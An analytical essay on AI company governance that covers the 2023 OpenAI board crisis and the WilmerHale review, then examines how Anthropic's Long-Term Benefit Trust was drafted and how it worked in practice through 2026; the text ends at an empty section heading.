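On Monday, November 20, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research lab at the company. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter to the board threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. The letter said Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. They also asked for two new lead independent directors, naming Hurd and Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter. Murati signed the letter, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

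Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, texted Altman and Nadella that hiring the whole company would mean paying employees about $25 billion for their equity, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares.

Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return, and by Wednesday he and Brockman had their jobs back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Taylor joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a member. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats at that point. Microsoft got a nonvoting observer at board meetings.

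### What the directors say they did not know

McCauley testified that Altman failed to tell the board about ChatGPT before OpenAI released it in November 2022. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Zilis's account warrants caution because she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but it agrees with McCauley's.

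The directors learned about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies, largely by chance. At a dinner, other founders and investors asked D'Angelo how the fund worked and whether it put OpenAI's investors at a disadvantage. He emailed the board, and the directors learned from the replies that Altman owned the fund. Toner was concerned that Altman had not disclosed this while serving as a director who was supposed to have no financial interest in OpenAI.

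McCauley also confirmed that three incidents involving safety reviews had contributed to the decision to dismiss Altman. OpenAI had a joint safety board that was meant to review models before release. According to McCauley, Altman said the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, the company's main model, when the directors believed it had not. She said he also did not tell them about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without a review, and claimed that OpenAI's legal department thought a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need one.

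The GPT-4 Turbo accusation in Sutskever's memo rested on secondhand evidence. Murati had supplied the screenshots, and Sutskever never spoke to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. He also did not check the memo's claim that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He said he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge. The directors had evidence besides the memo, including what they had seen themselves over ChatGPT and the fund, but they made a very serious accusation without checking all of it.

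Altman disputes the accusation. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, and he said he felt bad about the misunderstandings, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he also told the jury he considered himself honest and trustworthy. Toner told the same jury that no single event had led to the dismissal, and that the directors had seen a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to their oversight.

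### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a committee of the new board, made up of Taylor and Summers (OpenAI, 2023), hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It reported in March 2024, but OpenAI published only a summary.

According to OpenAI's summary of WilmerHale's review, a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman led to his dismissal. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable and without a full inquiry, and had not told key stakeholders in advance or given Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company.

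WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. This seems to contradict McCauley, who named three incidents involving safety reviews. Both accounts can be true if the directors objected to what Altman had told them about the reviews rather than to the danger of the models. Even then, being unable to trust those reports would be a safety problem, because a board needs accurate information about safety reviews to oversee safety.

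WilmerHale also concluded that the directors' public statement "accurately recounted" their decision and reasons. This means that they dismissed Altman because they thought he lacked candor, but the published summary leaves open whether he had misled them. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the criticism that the directors had made no full inquiry, because their statement had described "a deliberative review process".

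Both members of the committee supervising WilmerHale had joined the board as part of the deal that restored Altman, so the committee was not neutral. McCauley had doubted at the time whether Taylor could be impartial. Altman had earlier proposed Taylor as a director, and McCauley recalled Taylor saying in an interview for the seat that he had known Altman for a long time. At the trial, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about having made his return conditional on the old board's departure, with Nadella approving the new one. Some of the findings favor the old directors, however, and Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

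### Why the board lost

The directors' lack of information explains the loss of trust fairly well. A right to notice of product releases would have covered ChatGPT, and an enforced duty to disclose conflicts of interest would have covered the fund. Directors already have a broad legal right to company records, but it is of little use to a director who has never heard of the test in India or has no reason to ask who owns a fund. Still, by November the outside directors had a long memo from the company's chief scientist. They knew enough to make a decision but lacked evidence that would convince the staff.

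The directors also used their power badly. Sutskever, who had voted with them, testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. They had no lasting successor ready and never explained publicly what Altman had done. Murati, who knew about the dismissal beforehand and had supplied most of the memo's screenshots, later signed the letter in which employees told the directors that their conduct "made it clear you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". The directors might well have kept more of the staff on their side if they had checked the memo, named a credible successor and given their reasons.

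However, the directors had a reason for their secrecy. They had only the four votes they needed, and Altman had already tried to remove one of the four directors. If they had warned Microsoft or the other executives, Altman would have had time to win over Sutskever, who changed his mind within three days anyway. A slower and fairer process might not have led to a dismissal.

Pressure from employees and Microsoft best explains why the directors reversed Altman's dismissal. They still had the legal power to uphold it when they gave way. No court had overturned their decision, and with Altman and Brockman off the board, the three outside directors held a majority of its four seats even after Sutskever changed sides.

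Sutskever said he withdrew his support because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". The executives had given the board the same warning at a meeting and argued that destroying the company would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. She had a point under the company's own documents, since every investor and employee had agreed that the mission came before their money. But the staff were threatening to continue the same work at Microsoft, which had rights to OpenAI's technology and did not answer to the nonprofit. If the directors had let the company collapse, they would probably have lost control over the work without slowing it much.

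Employees' financial stakes made the threat stronger. OpenAI was worth a reported $80 billion to $90 billion, and Aprill and colleagues suggest that the employees' letter would have meant more if they had not stood to gain financially. Sutskever had about $4 billion in vested equity, though he testified that he was not worried about losing it. The 2019 rules kept most directors free of a financial stake but did not address the stakes of the people the directors needed to run the company. Aprill and colleagues conclude that Altman had gathered so much power that he, not the board, was in charge.

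Staff and investors cannot always defeat a board's formal rights. The OpenAI staff's threat to leave worked because Microsoft had the money, the license and the willingness to hire them all at once. Few businesses are so easy to move. When the Novo Nordisk Foundation disagreed with seven of the drugmaker's directors in 2025, the directors left and the foundation stayed in control. A drugmaker keeps its patents and factories when people leave, whereas Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology. An overseer's right to appoint directors is therefore probably more effective if the company has not licensed its models to an investor that could also hire its staff.

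### The changes by March 2024

When the review ended on March 8, 2024, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman. Altman rejoined the board, which also elected three new members, bringing it to seven. The new members were Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. All three had far more experience of large organizations than the directors who had left, which addressed Sutskever's complaint about inexperience, but none was the AI safety expert that Toner and McCauley had wanted.

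The board also adopted new governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. It set up new committees, including one on mission and strategy, and added the SSC later that year. The hotline gave staff a safer way to bring concerns to the board than Sutskever's disappearing email, and the conflict policy dealt with the kind of problem the startup fund had raised. Most of these measures were company policies, which a later board could repeal on its own.

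The nonprofit kept its legal control of the company until the 2025 restructuring. Its new directors could still dismiss Altman by majority vote. But the announced changes did not affect the employees' equity or Microsoft's license, so directors who tried would have faced much the same threat as their predecessors.

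## How Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was drafted in 2023

Anthropic's trustees elect directors, the directors supervise the chief executive, and the chief executive has no vote among the trustees. At OpenAI, by contrast, Altman sat on the board that oversaw him and had a vote on who else joined it. Anthropic wrote its arrangement into its charter when it closed its Series C funding round, which Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024) dates to May 24, 2023. It was therefore in place six months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

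The idea for the Trust dates to at least 2021, when Anthropic's investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would not elect its first director until 2023. In its 2023 announcement of the Trust, Anthropic said it had used the intervening time to look for weaknesses in the legal structure and consider candidates.

Anthropic also gave its reasons in the announcement. AI could do very great harm to people who have no dealings with its developer. Unlike customers and suppliers, the general public cannot negotiate better terms or walk away. A PBC's directors are allowed to protect the public but have little incentive to, because they answer only to stockholders and often receive part of their pay in stock. Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", one with the usual power over directors but without the usual interest in profit.

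Anthropic did not expect the Trust to get involved in daily business or ordinary commercial strategy. It wanted the trustees to focus on extreme events, for example by making sure the company's leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market. Trustees with such a limited role will learn little from routine contact with the company, so they depend heavily on their rights to notice and information.

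### Class T stock

The Trust's power comes from Anthropic's charter, which reserves certain board seats for the holder of Class T stock, and has almost nothing to do with how many shares the Trust owns. Notice.co's table of Anthropic's stock shows 1,000 Class T shares and about 760 million shares of other common stock. Morley and colleagues describe the financial claim attached to Class T as very small, and by 2026 Anthropic's prospectus described it as nonexistent. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, by contrast, controls its company through a large block of shares with extra votes and would lose influence if it sold them. The Trust has no comparable block to sell and no dividends to protect.

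*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* also makes Class T stock hard to eliminate. The stock continues indefinitely unless the Trust decides to convert it, and while it exists, Anthropic may not strip its holder of power. Without the second rule, the company might leave the Class T clauses alone and rewrite the separate article on the board's composition so that Class T could not elect any directors.

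Venture lawyers call a broader version of this protection a "no impairment" clause, which forbids a company to get around the specific promises in its charter. NVCA warns in the notes to its model charter that such clauses can be dangerous, because a disgruntled minority investor who has no specific right to rely on may base a claim on one. The danger is smaller at Anthropic because the protection covers one holder with a short list of rights.

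The charter analysis describes this apparently permanent protection as hard to reconcile with another article, which allows amendments to the Trust's rights if enough stockholders and directors agree. The override that the lawyers built into the Trust suggests that the protection blocks ordinary votes but not a large enough supermajority.

The lawyers put the Trust's rights to elect directors and receive notice in the charter, which also avoided the problem with private contracts that arose nine months later in the Moelis case.

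A private voting agreement could still affect how the Trust uses its shares. loops points out that the charter exempts "the entry into the Voting Agreement" from its restrictions on transferring Class T stock, which implies that the Trust is a party to that agreement. Stockholders commonly use voting agreements to promise to support one another's board candidates. If the Trust made such a promise, its trustees may have less freedom to choose directors than the charter suggests. Anthropic had not published the agreement, so loops could only raise this as a possibility.

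### From one seat to three

The Trust started with the right to elect one of Anthropic's five directors. It would later elect two and finally three, and it could remove the directors it had elected. The board stayed at five, so each seat the Trust gained came from other stockholders. By the last stage, holders of the voting common stock would elect one director and a group of preferred stockholders would elect another. When Anthropic created Class T stock, it also created a board seat to represent investors from the Series C round onward.

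| From | Seats the Trust could fill | Other directors' votes needed for a majority of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 1 | 2 |
| July 2024 | 2 | 1 |
| November 2024 | 3 | 0 |

The charter calls the start of the last stage the "Final Phase-In Date". A commenter on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quoted the definition, which sets it as the earlier of the close of business on May 24, 2027, and eight months after the board determines that Anthropic has raised a total of $6 billion. The 2027 date is exactly four years after the date Notice.co gives for the Series C round.

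The funding date came first. The analysis, written in mid-2024, gave November 2024 as the Final Phase-In Date, and its author later confirmed that date. Counting back eight months puts the board's finding in March 2024.

Public information about Anthropic's funding fits that month. A funding list in the same comments shows $124 million in 2021, $580 million in 2022, and $550 million from two rounds in May and August 2023. Amazon added $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024. These amounts total about $5.25 billion, $750 million short of the $6 billion threshold. But the list is clearly incomplete, since its entries through November 2024 add up to $9.3 billion and it gives a total of $13.7 billion. Unlisted investment, perhaps including more from Google, could easily have covered the difference. Amazon's March payment probably took Anthropic past $6 billion or close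 to it.

The Trust therefore gained its right to a majority about 30 months before the fixed date. For its first 18 months, it could not outvote the other directors.

Anthropic gave two reasons for delaying the Trust's full powers. It wanted time to correct an experimental structure, and it thought a young company works best with simple governance and few parties to satisfy, while a mature one affects more people and needs more checks. Tying the growth of the Trust's powers to fundraising follows from the second reason. An AI company spends much of what it raises on computing power, so funding roughly indicates how capable its models will become. However, a research advance could make models much more powerful without new funding, and the trustees would then have had to wait until a scheduled date to gain more power.

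The drafting also gave the board some control over the timing. The eight months began when the five directors made their finding, and the Trust could elect only one of them. A reluctant board might have put the finding off, although the fixed date in 2027 limited what it could gain by delay. The board seems to have acted promptly. A more cautious drafter could have made the eight months start automatically, for example when the company's accounts first showed $6 billion raised.

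Even three seats did not always guarantee control. According to loops, versions of the charter before September 2026 required certain matters listed in a private agreement to be approved by either the preferred stockholders' director or at least 61% of the directors. Three of five directors is only 60%, so the Trust's directors would have needed one of the other two to join them on those matters. Because outsiders could not see the list, they could not tell whether it covered routine financial decisions or something as important as dismissing the chief executive.

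The Trust's number of board seats grew as others invested in Anthropic, and the seats do not depend on any investment by the Trust itself. A venture investor, by contrast, receives a board seat in return for capital and usually gives it up at the IPO.

### Notice of a change in control

Anthropic's announcement described the Trust's notice rights as "protective provisions", a phrase venture investors use for their vetoes. The trustees receive advance notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the corporation or its business, but these rights do not let them block those actions.

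Under the 2024 charter, Anthropic had to give the Trust five calendar days to intervene before selling or transferring stock that carried at least 50% of the total voting power. This duty began in July 2024, the same month the Trust became entitled to its second director. According to loops, the charter in force in October 2026 requires notice of a transfer of a sufficiently capable model, which is a similar right over the company's technology.

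The trustees have good reason to care who holds the votes, even though buying ordinary shares cannot give anyone the Trust's own board seats. A buyer with half of the votes would have great influence over the other seats. It would also have much of the supermajority needed to override the Trust, because that calculation excludes Class T votes.

A 50% threshold is high for this purpose, because one buyer could acquire 49% of the votes in a single transaction without triggering the clause. The charter analysis favors a threshold of 2%, while acknowledging uncertainty about the burden on the company. That threshold would probably create a lot of paperwork, since a fast-growing start-up sells stakes of that size in ordinary funding rounds. A threshold of 10% or 20% would require far fewer notices and still cover most buyers who could later threaten the Trust.

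### An invented case: a long weekend

Suppose Anthropic plans to issue new shares carrying 55% of the votes to a single buyer, and it notifies the trustees at 6 p.m. on Friday, August 30, 2024. The charter counts calendar days, and the following Monday is Labor Day, so the trustees have two working days before Anthropic can complete the sale on the evening of Wednesday, September 4.

On Saturday the trustees ask the company for the contract, the board's papers and whatever it knows about the buyer's plans. They have a right to ask, but a reply on Thursday would come too late. Any directors they have elected can help, since directors have much better access to company records than stockholders do.

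At this point the Trust can elect two of the five directors. Suppose both seats are full and both directors oppose the sale. They can insist on a discussion and explain the danger to the Trust, but they need a third vote. If the other three directors support the buyer, the sale goes ahead on Wednesday. The trustees could replace both of their directors over the weekend and would still lose three to two. The trustees' best remaining option is to frighten off the buyer by making clear that the board majority will be hostile to it once the Trust can elect a third director in November.

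Suppose the same notice arrives a year later, when the Trust has three directors in place. The trustees call all three on Saturday and learn that one supports the sale. They can remove that director and elect another by written consent, if they can find someone suitable during a holiday weekend. The three directors then make a quorum on Tuesday and vote to withdraw the board's approval. The sale stops because the company cannot issue new shares without its board.

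The charter requires notice before the sale or transfer, but companies often sign a contract weeks before the deal closes. If Anthropic has already signed by the time of the vote, the three directors would have to choose between letting the sale proceed and breaking a binding contract, for which the buyer could sue. Notice before signing would give the trustees a much better opportunity to intervene.

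A board majority is also less useful if existing stockholders are selling their own shares. The company issues no stock, so the sale may not need the board's approval. The directors could stop it only if Anthropic's bylaws or contracts restrict how stockholders sell their shares.

Five days is therefore enough time for trustees to block a sale if they have a board majority and candidates ready to serve, and if the board can still refuse the sale, but trustees without a majority can only object.

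### The information agreement

A separate agreement with the company gives the trustees their right to information. According to Morley and colleagues, a request need only be reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. That purpose covers the company's whole effort to balance profit with the public good, so nearly all serious questions about safety would qualify.

The trustees may request resources as well as information. Trustees have other jobs and may not be able to interpret a technical report on their own. On a natural reading, they could ask for an engineer's time or for money to pay an outside expert. A venture investor normally has to examine a company's books at its own expense.

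Customer confidentiality is the broader of the two grounds the lawyers mention for refusing a request. The other is expense or effort, which Anthropic can cite only if it is clearly unreasonable and "manifestly exceeds" the benefit to the Trust.

The trustees might request test results to learn whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. Those results bear directly on the Trust's purpose, already exist and contain nothing about customers, so neither of the two grounds would justify a refusal. But if the trustees heard that a bank or a government agency was using a model dangerously and asked for the records, the company could cite customer confidentiality, even though the trustees may need to know about misuse by a large customer. A careful drafter would let the company remove customers' names or show the records to one trustee in confidence.

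The lawyers' two examples do not mention trade secrets, which NVCA's standard investor contract allows a company to withhold. This could be the most valuable difference between the two contracts for an AI overseer, because a developer can call almost anything about an unreleased model a trade secret. But the lawyers did not present their examples as a complete list, so the agreement may contain a similar exception.

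In ordinary times, a major investor under the NVCA contract receives accounts and budgets on fixed dates without asking, while the trustees, as the lawyers describe their power, have to request information. The trustees can ask for far more than an investor can, but like OpenAI's directors, they have to know what to ask about.

Contracts are usually easier to change than charters, so the lawyers applied one set of amendment rules to the charter, the trust agreement and the main contracts between the Trust and the company. Anthropic therefore cannot leave the Trust's board seats alone but reduce what the trustees may see through an easier contract amendment. Material changes need the agreement of the trustees and the stockholders, unless a supermajority of stockholders overrides the trustees. Until the Trust could elect a majority of the board, the trustees and the directors could also make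 changes together. That option had to end at that point because the trustees would then have been negotiating with a board they had largely chosen.

### A trust without beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people, such as a family's children, and these beneficiaries can go to court if the trustees neglect their duties. Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows to exist for a goal instead. Its property is the Class T stock, and the trustees must use the stock's powers for the goal stated in the trust agreement. Humanity could not in practice be the beneficiary, since nobody could say who was entitled to speak for it. Because the Trust has no beneficiaries to enforce it, the trust agreement gives that role to the company and to certain groups of long-standing stockholders.

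The Trust has the same purpose as Anthropic, so the trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company responsibly balances the three interests that every PBC must weigh. Willison (2026) compared successive charters and found that the 2021 version defined the public benefit as developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. The newer wording suits an overseer concerned with catastrophic risk a little better, because it emphasizes distant consequences. Both versions are too general to determine whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

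The trustees' purpose concerns profit as well as the mission. A commenter on the charter analysis wondered whether trustees have a positive duty to make sure that Anthropic earns a profit. The lawyers come close to describing such a duty when they write that trustees ensure the company combines the pursuit of profit with its mission. Trustees would probably be open to challenge if they elected directors who had pledged to close the company whatever the circumstances. They could still elect directors who give safety great weight, because the purpose does not specify how much each interest counts.

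OpenAI's 2019 agreement gave its directors a clearer priority by placing the mission above any obligation to make a profit. On paper, an OpenAI director had a stronger legal reason to sacrifice revenue than an Anthropic trustee has. But the Trust has a practical advantage because its trustees can change the board without first winning a board vote.

For three years, outsiders had to judge much of this from summaries. Rijo lists the trust agreement among the exhibits Anthropic filed with its prospectus in October 2026.

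### Choosing the trustees

The Trust has five voting trustees. Anthropic wanted people with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and required them to have no financial interest in the company. A sixth, administrative trustee is a Delaware trust institution with a few formal powers. Its presence helps ensure that Delaware's courts and law govern the Trust, which matters because the Trust relies on the state's purpose trust statute.

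Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, as the directors of a nonprofit hospital often do. They must consult the company first, but it cannot veto their choice. A venture fund also picks its own representatives, but unlike the trustees, those representatives make money if the company does well.

Letting trustees elect their own successors protects the Trust from the company better than annual appointments by Anthropic's board would have, because trustees who opposed the chief executive would not need the board's support to stay. The choice of the first trustees still has a lasting effect, since such a group tends to choose people it already knows and respects. If Anthropic's board had picked five undemanding trustees in 2023, the rules would have allowed them to keep choosing others like themselves.

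Trustees serve one-year terms. The lawyers wanted colleagues to re-evaluate each trustee often, which should make it easy to replace someone who stops doing the work. Trustees have no financial stake to encourage diligence, so some regular check is useful. But short terms also make dissent risky, because a trustee who wants to use the Trust's powers against the wishes of the other four can lose the position within a year without anyone having to give a reason for a dismissal. If the duty to consult also applies to reappointments, Anthropic's chief executive can comment each year on the people who choose most of the board.

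## The Trust in practice, 2023 to 2026

Of the five trustees who took office in 2023, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was still serving in October 2026. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* names the other four as Jason Matheny, head of the policy research institute RAND; Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend; Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action; and Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US.

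Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The Trust has not had five trustees since Matheny left. The table shows how many trustees were in office, and how many directors they had elected, after each change.

| Date | Change | Trustees | Trust-elected directors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
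| 2023 | The five founding trustees take office | 5 | 0 of 4 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | 4 | 0 of 4 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | 3 | 0 of 4 |
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps joins the board | 3 | 1 of 4 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings joins the board | 3 | 2 of 5 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine becomes a trustee | 4 | 2 of 5 |
| January 2026 | Tino Cuéllar becomes a trustee; Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 | 2 of 5 |
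| February 2026 | Chris Liddell joins the board | 3 | 3 of 6 |
| By May 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins the board | 3 | 4 of 7 |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 3 | 3 of 6 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke becomes a trustee | 4 | 3 of 6 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves to work for Anthropic | 3 | 3 of 6 |
| October 2026 | Chris Stubbs becomes a trustee | 4 | 3 of 6 |

### Fifteen months to fill a seat

The Trust was late in electing its first director, Kreps, who co-founded the data company Confluent. The election was due in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, but Anthropic did not announce it until May 29, 2024. Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy left at the same time, so the board still had only four members.

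The Trust took longer to fill its later seats. It became entitled to a second director in July 2024 and filled that seat ten months later with Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. It became entitled to a third in November 2024 and filled that seat fifteen months later with Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft.

When Anthropic (2026) announced Liddell's appointment, it did not attribute the choice to the Trust, so loops inferred the Trust's role by elimination. Anthropic said that the next appointment, of the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, gave Trust-appointed directors a majority. A majority of the seven directors is four, and Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan are only three, which supports the inference that the Trust also appointed Liddell.

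That majority ended when Kreps stepped down in May 2026, presumably over a conflict of interest, and loops found his seat still empty on October 7. The Trust has had the right to a majority since November 2024, but its directors outnumbered the others for less than four months of the following two years.

An even split on the board favors management, because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. In September 2026, for example, the three remaining Trust-elected directors could not have blocked a model release if the other three directors had all supported it. Those three were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, the investors' director. The Trust-elected directors could not have dismissed Dario Amodei on their own either. He would have had no casting vote because of his conflict of interest,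 but three votes out of six would not have passed the motion.

The trustees could have filled the vacancy at any time by electing a fourth director. The vacancy may do little harm in a quiet month, but it could do a great deal in an emergency, because the 2024 charter gave the Trust only five days' notice of a sale of control.

Some of the delay is excusable. The trustees have other jobs, and many people who know AI well work for Anthropic, invest in it or compete with it. For more than a year there were only three trustees to search. But trustees choose new trustees, so the shortage was partly their own doing, and these reasons don't fully explain a delay of fifteen months.

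Anthropic meanwhile enlarged the board from five seats to seven. Under the original plan, the common stockholders would have held only one of the five seats once the Trust held three, and one of the Amodeis would have needed the support of the investors or the trustees to stay on the board. With seven seats, the common stockholders can elect both Amodeis and the Trust has four seats, so the trustees reached their majority without having to decide whether a founder should leave the board.

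### What the trustees and directors know

Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise. Christiano had spent years working on technical AI safety and fitted that description better than anyone else who has served, and no one with a similar career has replaced him.

The four trustees in October 2026 had distinguished careers in other fields. They were Shah; Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank; Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis; and Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Kahn reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026) that Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense and technology, and has written about whether other scientists can reproduce research done with AI. He is probably the trustee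 best able to understand a technical report on a model's dangers.

Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had the closest connection to AI policy. He co-led a state working group on advanced AI models. Its 2025 study informed SB 53, a California law that protects whistleblowers at AI companies and makes large developers report safety incidents. He served as a trustee for less than seven months.

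The directors the Trust has elected are mostly experienced business leaders. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* cites the first Trust-elected director's record in building technology companies and his knowledge of data products. Investors might well have chosen Kreps for the same reasons. Narasimhan's background is more relevant to safety. He has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, and a drug company must satisfy a regulator that a product is safe enough before selling it. He and Liddell, who was also a deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term, made up the board's safety and risk committee in October 2026, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Hastings was the lead independent director.

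Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which is a fair reading of the list of trustees. Such a body can still be defended, because the trustees' main task is to pick directors and judge whether they are doing their job, and Bernanke and Fontaine have more practice at judging leaders under pressure than most AI researchers do.

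The weakness would appear in a dispute over evidence. If Anthropic's engineers told the trustees that an alarming test result was a false alarm, the trustees might have only days to decide whom to believe. An outside adviser could help but would not have a vote. Even one trustee who had worked on the problem for years would make the other four much harder to mislead.

### From trustee to executive

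On August 4, 2026, Anthropic hired Cuéllar as its first chief global affairs officer. Anthropic said that he had stepped down from the Trust to take the job and that the remaining trustees would choose his successor. According to *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026), he would report to Daniela Amodei, and his work would include relations with the US government. When he became a trustee in January, Anthropic (2026) had said that he planned to return to Stanford University that summer.

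Nothing public suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with Anthropic while he was a trustee, but his move straight from the Trust to a senior job there set a precedent that creates a problematic incentive for his successors. Trustees are not allowed to hold a stake in the company, but a senior job at a company worth about a trillion dollars is also a financial reward. A trustee who hoped for such a job would have a reason to stay on good terms with management.

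Whatever rules the Trust had in August 2026, they did not prevent Cuéllar from leaving to work for Anthropic. The stock exchanges' independence tests would not catch such a move, because they cover only whom a director worked for in the past three years. A rule barring trustees from working for Anthropic for a year or two after they leave the Trust would address this without much burden.

Stubbs had a weaker connection to the company. He had been senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, where he helped members get access to AI models, including Anthropic's Claude. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) notes that Anthropic announced his appointment less than three weeks after Harvard announced that he was leaving that role. He remained on the faculty's committee on generative AI.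 Since Harvard was the customer, his work there gave him no obvious reason to favor Anthropic's profits. But he advises a customer on AI while overseeing one of its suppliers, and he would be wise to stay out of Harvard's decisions about Claude.

The company's role in choosing trustees is harder to assess. The trustees have to consult the company before they choose, so it is unsurprising that Daniela Amodei praised Cuéllar, Bernanke and Stubbs in the announcements of their appointments. It is not public whether the trustees have ever appointed someone Anthropic's leaders advised against.

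### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Most of the trustees' regular information about models seems to come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety tests and protections that the company's models need as they become more capable. Before 2026, the policy gave the Trust the right to be consulted on changes to it, and the board then had to approve them. Under the policy, the trustees also received two documents before the company went ahead with a major release: a capability report on the dangerous things the model could do, and a safeguards report on whether the protections were good enough.

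Under the Trust's information agreement, the trustees must request any information they want, but the policy required Anthropic to send these reports without being asked. OpenAI's directors had no such protection when the company released ChatGPT.

A company policy is easy to change, however, and Anthropic made a large change in the third version, in 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange about the change between Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin criticized Anthropic for abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about a model's risks. Amodei defended the new version, saying it gave the company flexibility it needed.

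Amodei's defense has some merit. A company that stops alone may let less careful rivals take the lead, and a promise written years earlier may rely on the wrong test. But the change weakened the trustees' position, even if they still received every report. Under the old policy, a trustee who read that the protections were inadequate could point to a promise not to proceed. Without that promise, the trustee has to persuade the board that the danger outweighs the disadvantages of waiting.

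The trustees had a right to be heard on the new version. They did not prevent it, but the outcome does not show whether they supported it. Trust-elected directors held about half of the filled board seats during 2026, so the Trust's influence over the policy came as much from those directors' votes as from the trustees' advice.

Calvin also objected to Anthropic's frontier compliance framework because it had no binding provisions on internal deployment, the company's own use of a model. Pre-release reports leave a similar gap. A developer can use a powerful model for months to write code and run experiments before selling access to it, so a pre-release report would come too late if something went wrong during that time.

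### No known reversal

There is no publicly known case of the trustees changing an Anthropic decision about a model, a contract or a policy. They are known to have used their power only to make appointments. Shah has credited the Trust with putting Kreps and Hastings on the board. There are no reports that the trustees have removed a director or publicly opposed the company.

Anthropic has made some expensive decisions on safety grounds. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei cited the delayed release of its Mythos model, strict filters against biological misuse and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz's summary of the reply does not attribute any of these decisions to the Trust.

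This record would look the same whether the trustees were passive or were effective in private, with directors dropping bad ideas before outsiders heard of them. The U.S. Steel case gives a little reason to doubt the second explanation, because the press found out that the government's golden share had changed that company's plans. No similar story about Anthropic's Trust has emerged in three years, although trustees and directors who left during that time could have told one. Bahl and Robinson both praised Anthropic's leadership when they left.

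Private influence is also very hard to check. According to loops, the Trust does not have to make any public filings. It could publish a short annual statement of how often it had received notice of an action, requested information or been refused, without revealing what the requests concerned. Outsiders could then tell whether the Trust was overseeing the company privately or was inactive.

### The argument that the Trust is powerless

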